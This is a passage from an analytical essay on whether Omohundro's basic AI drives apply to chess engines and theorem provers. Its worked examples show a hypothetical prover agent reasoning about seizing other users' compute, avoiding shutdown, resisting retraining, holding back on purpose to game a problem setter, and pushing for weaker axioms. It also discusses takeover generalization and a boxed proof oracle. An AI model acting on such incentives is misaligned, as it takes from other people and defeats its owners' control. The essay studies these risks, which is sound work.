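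Newer versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a neural network instead of the hand-written sum, but they still search through legal moves and return one of them.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, which indicates how promising the move is. It also produces a value *v*, which estimates the result of the game from -1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

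Silver and colleagues list everything that goes into the network. It receives the squares that each side's pieces occupy in the current position and the seven before it, and whether any of those positions has occurred before. It also receives the side it is playing, the number of moves so far, each side's castling rights, and the number of moves without progress, since fifty of these make a draw.

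The outputs are just as limited. The network chooses one of 64 squares to move a piece from and one of 73 ways to move it, for a total of 4,672 combinations. Most are illegal in any given position, and the program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero.

AlphaZero simulates many continuations of the game before it moves. In each simulation it favours moves that have a high probability, that have led to good values so far and that it has seldom tried. It averages the values of the positions it reaches, and in match play it makes the move it has simulated most often. It examined only about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but it concentrated on the promising ones.

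DeepMind started the network with random parameters and let it play against itself. Each game ended with a score *z* of -1, 0 or +1 under the rules of chess. The training process then adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.4 and the player went on to win, the squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If the player lost, it is 1.4² = 1.96, so training corrects the estimate more strongly. The second term is smaller when the network's move probabilities **p** match π, the move probabilities produced by the search. The third penalizes large parameters. After 44 million training games, which took nine hours on thousands of specialized chips, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

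### Where the off switch would have to appear

Suppose AlphaZero plays the same position on two computers, and somebody is about to unplug one of them. The network receives the same input on both, so it can't respond to the difference, whatever it learned in training. Even if the input showed the difference, none of the network's 4,672 outputs would affect the plug. On the causal-diagram test, the program has no control incentive over its power supply, because no path leads from its move through the plug to its score.

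AlphaZero's search doesn't extend to the next game. Every simulated line ends when the game ends, and the value estimates only that game's result. Training does link games, since a move AlphaZero makes today changes the data it learns from and therefore how it plays tomorrow. But training scores each position only by the result of its own game, so a move that lost the current game would be scored -1 even if it made later games easier.

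Hardware is the most interesting case because the program really would benefit from more of it. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero plays better when it has more time per move. In a later one-line summary, Omohundro argued that if a player's goal is good chess and extra resources would improve its play, it should try to get more resources. The second condition is true of AlphaZero, but the conclusion doesn't apply to a program whose only outputs are chess moves.

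In the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, people made all the decisions about resources. They gave AlphaZero four chips, gave Stockfish 64 processor threads and a gigabyte of memory for storing its analysis, and allowed each program one minute per move. They also turned off "pondering", which is calculating during the opponent's turn, and had AlphaZero resign once its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%.

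Stockfish also relies on its developers for improvement rather than improving itself. A commenter on the blog post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes how developers propose a change to the code and accept it only if the changed version holds its own in a long series of test games. This process makes Stockfish stronger year after year, but the program's only role is to play the games.

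### Pieces, space and the safety of the king

Omohundro's mechanism does operate within the game. AlphaZero learns from a score that depends only on whether it wins, draws or loses. Its code does not specify that a queen is worth more than a pawn or that a sheltered king is better than an exposed one. If material and king safety influence its play, it is because they helped it win in training, which makes them instrumental.

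AlphaZero is better evidence of this than Stockfish 8, because Stockfish 8's programmers wrote the same values into its evaluation by hand. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) uses 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's code as a reference for studying what AlphaZero learned. One is material, which gives each piece a value that changes with the phase of the game. Another is king safety, which accounts for the enemy pieces attacking the squares around the king, the strength of the king's shelter and the number of pawns nearby.

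King safety resembles the basic drive of self-protection, because a player whose king is checkmated can't carry out any other plan. Extra material and mobility resemble resources, because they help whether the player wants to attack, defend or push a pawn to the far end of the board. They would also help with many other final goals, such as forcing a draw or making the game last as long as possible. One exception is losing chess, a variant in which extra material is a burden because a player wins by running out of pieces.

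AlphaZero sometimes passes up chances to regain material or protect its king, as one would expect if it treated these as instrumental goals. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) examines positions in which AlphaZero's choices differ from what people would expect. In some of them, it is behind in material and could try to win it back, but instead it improves its position on the king's side of the board or gains space. In another, it advances the pawns in front of its own king, which removes some of the king's defenders, and in another it leaves the king in the centre rather than castling to safety. According to the paper, people tend to make the king safe as soon as possible, whereas AlphaZero gives more weight to space and active pieces.

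Stockfish sometimes counts extra pieces, which have only instrumental value, as an advantage even when they can't help win the game. The post on Stockfish's limits shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through, while Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. A human player can tell that this is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until it searches far enough ahead to find the draw under the fifty-move rule. One commenter says that such positions are rare, and that code to detect them has not added enough strength in test games to justify the extra complexity. An approximation that usually works can therefore remain in a very strong program, because code is selected for its average results.

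Clock time is as general a resource as exists in chess, because a player with more of it left can do almost anything better. But neither AlphaZero nor Stockfish learned to value time in the way that AlphaZero learned to value space. AlphaZero's network has no input for a clock, and in the match against Stockfish it had a fixed minute for every move, so it could not save time for later moves. When Stockfish plays under a tournament clock, a routine that its programmers wrote divides up the remaining time.

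The analogy supports one part of Omohundro's argument well. A process that rewards only the final result can produce a player that protects some things and accumulates others, even if nobody programmed it to. However, the king is a piece in the game, and a program that loses its king keeps running. Guarding the king therefore gives no reason to expect that the program would guard the computer it runs on.

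### Broersen's objection

Jan Broersen thinks Omohundro's argument goes wrong at this point. He made the criticism in a December 2018 post on the blog of Responsible Intelligent Systems, a European research project, after an article in Vox led him to Omohundro's paper. He said he had looked online for someone with the same criticism and found nobody.

He begins by doubting that chess programs seek goals at all. People define a chess program's search space, the game of chess, and write the algorithm that searches it. In his view, the goal of winning belongs to those people. He thinks this is true whether the algorithm uses hand-written rules, neural networks or evolution, since these are all only ways of finding good strategies within the same space.

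But he is willing to grant AI researchers what philosophers call the intentional stance, which means describing a system as if it had beliefs and goals because this helps predict what it does. His main objection is that even a goal in this looser sense has meaning only relative to the search space people defined it for. For a chess program, winning means reaching certain positions by legal moves. He therefore considers it "impossible by definition" that a program with enough computing power would start to look for ways of winning outside the game.

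Broersen anticipates the reply that the search space could be larger. He says this begs the question, because an algorithm allowed to choose among actions in the wider world will of course be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes. He gives the example of a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, and says nobody should be surprised if it kills its opponent after someone teaches it chess.

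The main objection is correct about how Stockfish and AlphaZero choose moves. More computing power lets them examine more chess positions, but those positions contain no information about the computer's power supply. Becoming stronger at chess would therefore not lead such a program to start protecting its power supply.

The charge of begging the question is weaker. Omohundro's argument is conditional, so anyone who says that its conclusion follows from its premises agrees with him. The drone example also makes the conclusion look more trivial than it is, because the drone was built to kill people. Omohundro's robot needs only ordinary abilities that a designer might give it for harmless reasons.

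### The player that crashed its opponents

A program can affect the world outside its search space without representing that world, so "impossible by definition" is also too strong if it is meant to cover every effect a search can have.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 class competition between programs that played a version of tic-tac-toe in which players had to get five in a row on a board with no edges. Most of the entries searched ahead for good moves. One was a neural network that its makers had evolved, using a program that repeatedly varied a population of networks and kept the ones that did best. The network took in the board and gave the coordinates of its next move, which could be enormous because of the way it encoded them.

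Evolution produced a strategy of moving early to an extremely distant square. This won many games because the opponents' programs enlarged their stored board to include the square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

The network had no model of memory, of other programs or of crashing. The authors point out that evolution in general has no foresight. Networks that happened to make distant moves won more often, and selection kept them regardless of why they won. Omohundro expects a capable system to plan to take an opponent out of action, but in this case no system planned anything.

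Broersen could fairly say that the network never left its search space, since its makers had allowed moves to distant squares. The trouble arose because the rules of the game did not describe the computers it was played on. Under the rules, a distant move was only a bad move, but on a real computer it also required memory, and the selection process counted the wins that followed. A valid proof that distant moves are useless in tic-tac-toe would not have protected the other players.

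AlphaZero's training gave it much less opportunity for this. The board has a fixed size, the program rules out illegal moves, and the rules of chess determine who has won. AlphaZero also played both sides, so there was no separate opposing program to crash.

In principle, a less carefully engineered chess program could still learn to take memory from other programs. Suppose its search has no memory limit. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system may close other programs to free some up. A player that happened to search very widely early in the game could trigger this, have more memory for the rest of the game and so win more often. If the network controlled how the search used memory, training could reinforce this habit, even though no part of the player would represent the programs that were closed. This is a thought experiment, and AlphaZero's network might never learn to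 exploit such an indirect benefit. A programmer could also prevent it by capping the memory.

The tic-tac-toe story is one of 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so it can't be used to estimate how often such accidents happen. It does show that they can happen, and that they differ from the basic drives in an important way. A system with a drive to gather resources would look for another way to get them if the first one failed. An evolved habit of making distant moves would stop working once somebody fixed the opponents' programs, and evolution would have to produce a new habit by chance.

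### The dispute over whether chess programs have goals

Broersen was willing to talk as if chess programs had goals. Others are not, and the disagreement flared up again after August 2025, when *The Problem*, an essay that relies on the example of Stockfish, appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. The essay is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with today's methods to cause human extinction.

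In the essay, an AI's behaviour is goal-oriented if it "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome", whether or not the AI has humanlike desires or emotions. MIRI offers Stockfish as an existing example. The program never plays less well out of fairness or mercy, whatever its opponent does. If the opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another, and it prepares for obstacles many moves in advance. MIRI argues that an AI able to complete long, difficult tasks in the real world would need the same persistence, and would then treat human interference as another obstacle.

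*Chess bots do not have goals*, a LessWrong post written in response, argues that "trying to win" describes such a program only when we consider just legal chess moves. After training, the program receives no reward for winning. It doesn't protest if the opponent makes an illegal move, or try to cheat in return. It doesn't set traps that only a weak player would fall into, try to frustrate a human opponent, or look for more games to win. A person trying to win might do any of these things.

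The post adds that the program isn't aware that the positions it receives belong to the same game. This isn't quite right for AlphaZero, whose input includes the last eight positions and the number of moves so far. But the broader point still holds, because the input includes nothing about earlier games or who the opponent is.

The post's more general argument is that a great many utility functions rank legal moves the same way "win the game" does, but only a few of those would also look like a desire to win if we extended them to the real world. Training on chess can't favour those few. If anything, it works against them, because any part of the network that dealt with the world outside the board would use capacity needed for chess. The robot trained on matches of 100 games raised a similar difficulty, but its behaviour would have revealed its goal when somebody reached for the switch. A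 program that can only output chess moves never faces a situation that would reveal its goal in this way.

A MIRI employee who had worked on the essay replied in the comments that chess systems do pursue goals, and are safe instead because their action space is very small. Someone could list all their possible outputs in advance and check whether any of them is liable to kill everyone. A general system has far too many possible outputs to check this way, which the employee considers a key reason why making such systems safe is hard.

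This explanation fits AlphaZero, which has 4,672 possible moves, better than the explanation that it has no goal. But the effect of an output depends on what receives it. Someone checking a list of possible tic-tac-toe moves would have thought a distant square harmless unless they knew how the other programs stored the board. AlphaZero's outputs are easy to check because there are few of them and they normally go to a program that only updates a chessboard.

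The two sides disagree less than the post's title suggests. Its author agrees that the program optimizes winning, or a proxy for it, within the domain of legal moves. The author also accepts the explanation based on action space, but complains that MIRI's essay doesn't give it. The employee says that MIRI never meant to claim that a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimization, and has never heard anyone there express that belief. According to the employee, the example was meant to answer people who think that AI will never outperform humans at cognitive tasks or pursue a goal over a long period. The employee also agrees that today's general systems may not pursue their goals very robustly, and that making them do so may be hard.

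Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "goal", since both sides would make the same predictions about what Stockfish will do next. The post uses the word when a simple description predicts what a system does across all the situations it might face. "Trying to win" doesn't predict a chess program's behaviour that well, because the program ignores countless real-world ways of winning. MIRI's definition requires only that the system keep steering towards an outcome, which Stockfish plainly does within a game.

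The author and the employee make different predictions about a system with narrow training and a wide range of outputs. On reflection, the author decided that the number of outputs was the wrong criterion and that the narrowness of the training mattered more. If someone trained a language model to play chess, the author would expect it to become good at chess without acquiring a desire to win, because nothing in the training would reward one. The employee's test gives no such assurance, since nobody could check everything a language model might write. Neither offers an experiment. The language models that have tampered with a chess match don't settle the question either, because companies had trained them on far more than chess.

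### What "sufficiently powerful" adds

In his 2008 paper, Omohundro applies his argument to AI systems of any design "as long as they are sufficiently powerful". Whether chess programs are counterexamples depends on what kind of power he means.

"The Basic AI Drives" predicts these drives in "sufficiently advanced" AI systems. If "advanced" means skilled at the task, chess programs refute the prediction. Stockfish is rated about 3,700, whereas the human record is 2,882, yet its greater skill has brought it no closer to resisting shutdown. Unlimited computing power wouldn't change this either. A program that could search every line to the end of the game would no longer need to estimate material or king safety, because it could calculate the result of each move. It would lose even the in-game counterparts of the drives, and its search would still contain only chess positions.

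Omohundro did suggest how a narrow system might acquire the drives. In his Memphis talk, he predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful system, including those the other speakers had discussed, would converge on the same architecture through learning and self-improvement. AlphaZero shows that learning alone need not lead there. It went from random moves to superhuman play within hours, but its inputs and 4,672 outputs stayed the same. Training could change the numbers inside the network, but it could not add new kinds of input or action.

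The talk also contains a better reading of the phrase, in which power means having a world model that includes the system's own situation and actions that can change that situation. Omohundro's definition of intelligence already refers to actions in the world, and part of his argument depends on the system having "at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions". Chess programs have neither such a world model nor such actions, so his argument would predict that they never resist being switched off, and they never do.

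This reading would make the claim impossible to test if "sufficiently powerful" simply meant "powerful enough to show the drives", because any system that didn't show them would count as too weak. To avoid this, one has to decide whether a system qualifies before observing its behavior, based on what inputs it receives, what it can do and how far ahead its goal extends. Stockfish and AlphaZero fail on all three counts, as anyone can check from their design.

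Broersen's last argument is that a system that does qualify would be hard to build. He can't see what a completely general search space would look like or how anyone could manage it, since it would have to be infinite in many dimensions. Chess avoids the problem because its rules determine the result of every move, so programmers can write them into the search. No such rules determine how an owner will react if a robot blocks the off switch, so a program would have to learn to predict this from experience or from what people have written. A system that learned from a large part of human writing would have material for such predictions even if its designers wanted it only for chess.

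## Would a theorem prover rewarded for proofs seek compute and protect itself?

Extra compute is far more useful in mathematics than in chess, because no computer could ever prove every theorem. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a large enough computer could in principle work out the best move in each, and more hardware would then not improve its play.

A theorem prover looks for a chain of valid steps from axioms and known theorems to the statement it has to prove. According to Wolfram's *Science Technology QA for Kids and others LIVESTREAM April 10 2026 Transcript* (2026), practical proof software works forwards from the known theorems and backwards from the goal, and tries to make the two paths meet. If there are ten possible steps at each point and the shortest proof is eight steps long, a search that only goes forwards may have to examine 100 million sequences, while searching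 four steps from each end takes about 20,000. Making the proof two steps longer multiplies the work by 100 for the forward search and by 10 for the search from both ends. With more compute, the prover can therefore keep finding new proofs, though each gain takes more compute than the last.

Nobody can work out in general how much compute will be enough to find a proof. If a program could calculate an upper limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof from the statement's length, it could check every text up to that limit and determine whether the statement had a proof. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every statement.

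Some searches can also go on forever. Yedidia and Aaronson, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, describe a simple idealized computer with 7,910 internal states. It presumably never stops running, but nobody can prove this from ZFC, the set theory axioms most mathematicians use as a foundation, if those axioms are consistent. A prover searching for such a proof would fail even with every computer on Earth, and the failure alone would not show whether a longer search might succeed.

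A prover that values finding proofs can have a reason to care about physical machines, because finding a proof is an event that takes place in a computer at a particular time. On the causal-diagram test, a path can run from the prover's decisions, through its processors and power supply, to the number of proofs it finds. This is how the machine in Minsky's example comes to need the Earth's resources for an abstract problem. A goal that concerned only mathematical facts would not give the prover this reason. For example, whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof does not depend on anything the prover does, so a utility function that scored only this fact would give every action the same score.

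### Three kinds of theorem prover

A fixed-budget search program receives a statement, a time limit and a memory limit. It tries proof steps in an order its programmers specified, and stops when it finds a proof or reaches a limit. Nothing in the program represents either limit as something anyone could change.

Removing the limits would not make a theorem prover look for more compute. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson describes a program that lists every consequence of the ZFC axioms and halts only if it finds a contradiction, such as a proof that 1 + 1 = 3. If the axioms are consistent, it runs forever. A programmer could make it halt at a chosen theorem instead, turning it into a very slow theorem prover that eventually finds a proof if one exists. This program could use unlimited memory, but it would have no way to obtain more, so it would stop when the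 disk was full.

A learned prover contains a neural network trained to choose steps that lead to valid proofs. It may prefer proofs in the sense that AlphaZero prefers wins. It can also have instrumental goals within mathematics, such as proving a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove a larger one. A lemma useful in many proofs resembles a resource, as extra material does in chess. The network's information about the outside world depends on its training. A network trained only on formal statements has no information about its power supply, whereas a language model has been trained on text about data centres, cloud accounts and mathematicians.

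A planning agent has the goal of finding proofs and can act in the world through tools such as a command line, an email account and a budget. It might rent a server, ask a mathematician for help, or delete other people's jobs from a shared computer. The table compares the three systems with the premises of Omohundro's argument.

| Premise | Fixed-budget search program | Learned prover | Planning agent |
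|---|---|---|---|
| Has a goal about the world | No | Not necessarily, since success in training doesn't require one | Yes, if it values proofs it will find later |
| Predicts the effects of its actions | Only within the proof | Within the proof, and perhaps beyond it after training on ordinary text | Yes |
| Can act on its own situation | No | Not if its output goes only to a sound proof checker | Yes, through its tools |
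| Picks what best serves the goal | By fixed rules, among proof steps | Approximately, among proof steps | Approximately, among actions in the world |

A developer can cross these boundaries with a small change. Suppose a learned prover can output a request for ten times as much compute, and the computer grants it automatically. If requests lead to more proofs, training will reinforce them, even if the network has no representation of a computer. This prover seeks compute in a limited sense, because it would not look for another source if somebody removed the option, whereas a planning agent might.

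### A hundred theorems

A hypothetical planning agent has a week to work on 100 theorems. It would prove 40 of them with one unit of compute and 55 with ten. Getting the nine extra units takes as long as working on five theorems.

If it skips five theorems at random, it attempts the other 95 and expects to prove 0.55 × 95, or about 52. Even if it would have proved all five it skipped, it still proves 50. An agent that values the total number of proofs should therefore get the extra compute. If it skips theorems at random, getting the compute is worthwhile as long as it takes no more time than attempting 27 theorems.

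If the agent can rent the units of compute, that may be its best plan. But suppose it can only take them from another user's account, and the agent's owner will shut it down before it proves anything if somebody notices. If the probability that somebody notices is *q*, the agent expects (1 − *q*) × 52.25 proofs, which is more than 40 only if *q* is below about 23%. A modest chance of being noticed is enough to deter this agent, because it would be risking 40 proofs to gain about 12.

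The incentive also depends on how the agent measures success. The chess robot that valued the fraction of games it won could be indifferent to survival, but a prover that values the fraction of its theorems it proves still benefits from more compute, which raises that fraction from 40% to about 52%. If it needs only 30 proofs and gets no credit for more, it has much less to gain. Assuming it has an independent 40% chance of proving each theorem, it already has about a 98.5% chance of reaching 30. More compute would make success almost certain, but the attempt would not be worthwhile if it carried a 2% risk of losing everything.

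### One hard theorem and no deadline

The calculation changes if the agent has a single hard theorem to prove and gets a utility of 1 if it ever finds a proof and 0 otherwise. Gathering compute no longer takes time away from other theorems, so even a delay of decades does not in itself lower its utility.

Even without a deadline, the agent has a reason to want a faster computer, because something might end its search before it finds a proof. If a proof existed and the agent were certain to keep running with enough memory, a slow search would find it as surely as a fast one.

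Suppose the search would take 1,000 years on one computer, and each year there is a 1% chance that something will permanently stop the agent. Its chance of finishing is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If it can divide the work evenly among a hundred computers, the search takes ten years. Even if it needs 20 years to obtain them, its chance of finishing is 0.99^30, or 74%. If it instead keeps its one computer and reduces the yearly risk to 0.1%, its chance is 37%. Doing both would raise the chance to 97%, so this agent has strong reasons to gather compute and to protect itself.

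It also has reason to take gambles that the agent with 100 theorems would refuse. A plan to seize the hundred computers might have a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of getting the agent shut down for good. Trying it would still give the agent about a 7% chance of finding the proof. If it does nothing, its chance is less than a thousandth of that, so it has too little to lose for the threat of shutdown to deter it.

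Finding the proof would remove most of these incentives. A proof checker can usually verify a proof with far less computation than the search took, so the agent has less reason to keep checking its work than the room-cleaning AI in Salib's example. But if there is no proof, the search never ends and the incentives remain. Few mathematicians would deliberately set a problem without a deadline, since they want an answer in their lifetimes, but they might leave the deadline out of the goal because it seemed too obvious to write down.

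### Staying on, and letting a better prover take over

Extra compute can change whether an agent wants to stay on. In the example of the 100 theorems, suppose the agent now scores +1 for each proof, -1 for each failed attempt, and 0 for each theorem it never attempts. With one unit of compute, it expects 40 successes and 60 failures, for a score of -20, so it would rather be off. With ten units and 95 attempts, its expected score is 9.5, so it would rather stay on. If it can obtain the extra compute, it should get it and then avoid being shut down.

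The agent's reason to protect itself also depends on whose proofs it values. Suppose the owner wants to replace it with a newer agent that can prove 60 of the 100 theorems. If the agent values only its own proofs, being replaced loses it the 40 it would have proved. If it values proofs no matter who finds them, replacement gains it 20, so it has a reason to help. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* describes self-preservation in a way that fits this case, as a tendency to want systems that share one's goal to exist. The agent's own survival then matters only to the extent that other systems would not do the same work.

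An agent that is willing to be replaced may still be unsafe to switch off. If the owner shut it down without replacing it, or replaced it with a system that did no mathematics, the agent would lose 40 proofs under either way of counting.

### Protecting the goal, and changing the rules

Mathematicians want proofs to be understandable as well as correct, and Wolfram notes that they hope a proof will explain why a result is true. Suppose the owner decides to retrain the prover to value only proofs that people can follow, and that this would reduce the number it finds from 40 to 25. Judged by its current goal, the change loses 15 proofs, so a planning agent has a reason to prevent the retraining or to persuade the owner that its present proofs are clear enough. A fixed-budget search program would have no such reason, because it does not predict that anyone will edit it.

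A prover might also gain by changing which axioms it is allowed to use. According to Aaronson, his and Yedidia's machine runs forever if a stronger set of axioms, called SRP, is consistent. A prover limited to ZFC cannot prove that the machine runs forever, but it could if its owner let it assume that SRP was consistent. If the agent values proofs from whatever axioms its owner accepts, it has a reason to argue for accepting more. It would gain even more from contradictory axioms, because every statement follows from a contradiction. If its utility function specified the original axioms, a proof from new ones would add no utility.

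### Influence over which problems it gets

An easier way to find more proofs is to work on easier problems. The agent with 100 hard theorems can raise its total from 40 to about 52 by getting more compute, but if it could persuade its owner to replace them with 100 simple ones, it would prove all 100. If it could choose its own problems, it could keep proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on. A faster computer would still let it produce more of these trivial proofs.

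The incentive can arise even if the prover never speaks to its owner. In a 2021 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that developers might train a theorem prover with a system that sets problems for it to solve. Suppose the setter makes the problems harder whenever the prover solves more than half of a set. A prover that can solve 55 of 100 problems could solve all 55 today and then 30 of a harder set tomorrow, for a total of 85. If it solved only 50 today, it would get a similar set tomorrow and could solve 55 of those, for a total of 105. If it values both days' proofs and can predict how the setter will respond, it should hold back today. A myopic prover would solve all 55. Ngo did not discuss this possibility, and the figures show only that holding back would produce more proofs in total.

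In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky considers a different danger in letting a prover influence its problems. The piece is a conversation between Alice, who is trying to design a safe question-answering AI, and Bob, who looks for flaws. Alice ends up with an AI that produces proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance. A verifier reads each proof and outputs a single 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work, but objects that it would be nearly useless for protecting the world from other AIs. His own research group spends most of its time thinking of theorems rather than proving them.

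Alice then proposes that the AI suggest theorems too. Bob replies that this would give it many more ways to influence people, particularly if it suggested designs for future AI systems and proved things about them. A correct proof guarantees that the theorem is true, but not that people will be better off building something because of it.

### The dangers people have suggested

Somebody once asked on LessWrong how an AI could be dangerous if its developers trained it only to take formal statements and return machine-readable proofs. They suggested four ways:

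1. The AI could find bugs in the software that checks its proofs instead of solving the problems. They thought this would be a failure but probably not a dangerous one.
2. People could use it to do harm, for example by breaking cryptography.
3. It could somehow learn about the outside world and shape its outputs to manipulate it, perhaps to get more compute or easier questions.
4. It could be safe as described, but become dangerous after some modification.

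Only the third danger involves the basic AI drives. The asker's example of it was a prover that takes over the world, or even the galaxy, to get more compute. The asker also pointed out that the AI would not need any training data from outside mathematics, which would presumably make such an outcome less likely.

One reply argued that the third danger was too narrow. Developers who train a system they do not understand might produce an agent whose preferences about theorems generalize to preferences about the real world. Such an agent could want many things besides compute and easier questions. If information about its surroundings leaked in, the agent could use it to exploit weaknesses in the hardware, the software or the people using it.

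That reply offers a possible cause but no reason to think it likely. A prover trained to solve theorems could just as well have preferences that cover only proof steps. A prover that had seen only formal statements would also have to infer from very little evidence that it was running on a computer with an owner. The concern is more plausible for a prover built from a language model, which has that information from the start, though it would still need preferences that made the information relevant.

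Two other replies raised dangers that do not require any drives. Answers to mathematical questions about physics might make it easy to build terrible weapons. People might also trust the AI so much that they relied on proofs too long to check, and one of those proofs could be wrong. Another commenter considered this last danger very mild compared with those from other AI systems.

The MIRI employee who took part in the argument over *Chess bots do not have goals* was also fairly relaxed about theorem provers. The post's author had asked whether a narrow AI more useful than a chess program, such as a theorem prover, would be safe however intelligent it was. The employee answered that this depends heavily on how people build it, but guessed that "the vast majority of theorem-provers are basically safe", even under strong optimization. The employee had not looked into the question, though, and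 invited people who had to comment. The employee could also imagine ways of building a prover that risked dangerous generalization, but was unsure whether anyone used them much in practice.

This assurance is weaker than the one the employee gave about chess, because nobody could list every possible proof in advance and check whether any is dangerous, as one could with AlphaZero's 4,672 moves. A sound proof checker instead limits what a proof can do by reducing the response to a yes or a no. That protection is weaker if people also read the proofs, or if the checker has a bug.

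### Ngo and Yudkowsky on mathematical AI

In their September 2021 conversation, which MIRI published, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that his view ruled out very little, but that he would not know how to build such an AI without killing everybody. Still, he thought that if an AI that only proved theorems could somehow save the world, building one would immediately become the most important line of research. He later asked readers not to present any of his replies as his main argument, because what he says depends on where the other person disagrees.

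Ngo expected that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better than people at it "without having goals about real-world outcomes". He saw the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could perform a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic (inclined to pursue goals).

Yudkowsky answered that people who do not know what proving theorems requires will tend to overestimate how separate it is from other abilities. He said humans prove theorems by reusing reasoning they developed for making stone tools and dealing with one another. He argued that if Ngo understood how they did this, Ngo would find it more plausible that skill at proofs could generalize to manipulating people. He compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Even if the system never drove a blue car in training, it would have nearly everything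 it needed to drive one.

The comparison with humans is weaker evidence than it may appear. Evolution never selected our ancestors for proving theorems, so the abilities people use for mathematics must have developed for something else. A machine that learns mathematics directly need not share that history. Ngo similarly said that humans learned in environments where they had to survive rather than solve mathematics problems. He also warned of an opposite bias, towards treating different abilities as one when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears and so assumed that any mind that could see could also hear.

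Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky had described a kind of prover that might avoid the problem. He suggested that an AI might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. It would play against itself, memorize a huge number of relatively shallow patterns in proofs, and search very deeply. He was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out.

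Ngo instead imagined an AI that understood mathematics more deeply than people do but perhaps understood nothing else. Yudkowsky thought an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more concerned about one at Einstein's level.

He also pointed out that human mathematics is "very much about goals", because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. A system like GPT-3 would need something like AlphaZero's search around it to direct its work, but that search might be powerful enough without being able to reason about itself. He therefore thought it plausible that a non-agentic superhuman theorem prover would be much easier to build, though he acknowledged that he could be wrong.

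A few minutes later, Yudkowsky made the broader and more pessimistic claim that the likely successors to current machine-learning systems were "extremely liable" to generalize to taking over the world if they became superhuman enough at almost anything. He thought a theorem prover would plausibly reach a higher level of ability before this happened, especially if developers kept the search separate from a fairly shallow pattern-recognition network. He added that this was not a general formula for safety. He did not say how good at mathematics a prover would have to be before it became dangerous, so a very strong prover that showed no drives would not refute him.

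Ngo disagreed most strongly about self-modelling, which a prover would need to protect itself. Self-modelling is built deeply into almost every organism, but he thought an AI was very unlikely to develop it without significant pressure from training. Yudkowsky worried that training might unintentionally produce something very close to a self-model, particularly if it was even slightly useful for the task.

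The examples with 100 theorems and one theorem show when a prover would benefit from a model of itself. If its compute is fixed and each attempt counts separately, such a model can raise its score only by helping it use its allotted time well. If the prover can seek more compute or affect which problems it gets, a model of its own situation could help it prove more theorems, so training could favor developing one.

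### Where mathematics becomes science

Developers who wanted a more useful prover might ask it for scientific results as well. Yudkowsky gave Ngo several reasons to expect more danger from an AI that does science. People have to understand and judge its answers, whereas a machine can check a proof. It has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. It may also have to plan experiments, which requires searching for actions that have particular effects. But he thought some of the reasoning science requires, such as inferring hidden causes, might also turn out to be part of mathematics.

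Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, make a similar argument about AI that could automate large scientific projects. They say such work requires overcoming new and varied obstacles to reach an outcome, and that any AI capable of it will be well described as taking actions to achieve goals. Finding a hard proof also requires getting past new obstacles, but apart from running out of compute, these can all be mathematical.

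A commenter on the LessWrong post *Without Fundamental Advances Misalignment and Catastrophe* argued instead that an AI that can build a fusion rocket is dangerous unless people take special precautions. The commenter thought an AI that only designs a rocket from general principles is probably not dangerous, as long as nobody selects its designs for their exact effects on the world. Theorem proving fits the safer description especially well, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what happens after somebody reads it. But a developer can lose this advantage by rewarding the total number of proofs a system finds over months, because that total also depends on whether the system keeps running and how much compute it has.

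Omohundro wants better theorem provers, and said in a LessWrong discussion that he had been waiting for language models to become proficient at theorem proving. He and a colleague propose "provable contracts", which would use formal verification to establish who is accountable for an AI system and to make infrastructure secure enough that even malicious AI could not cause harm. Wanting better provers is consistent with his argument about the chess robot, because a prover can be very good at finding proofs without having any goal that depends on how many it finds.

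## How are real theorem provers rewarded, and how have they gamed the reward?

Developers usually reward a theorem prover for one proof at a time. AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and NanoProof differ in how they search and in the reward they get for a proof, but none of them is rewarded for the total number of proofs it finds over a week. A reward for that total gave the hypothetical agent with 100 theorems its reason to gather compute.

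### AlphaProof and an open version of it

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal (Google DeepMind, 2024). According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof translated 80 million mathematical statements into formal language and then learned to prove them by reinforcement learning.

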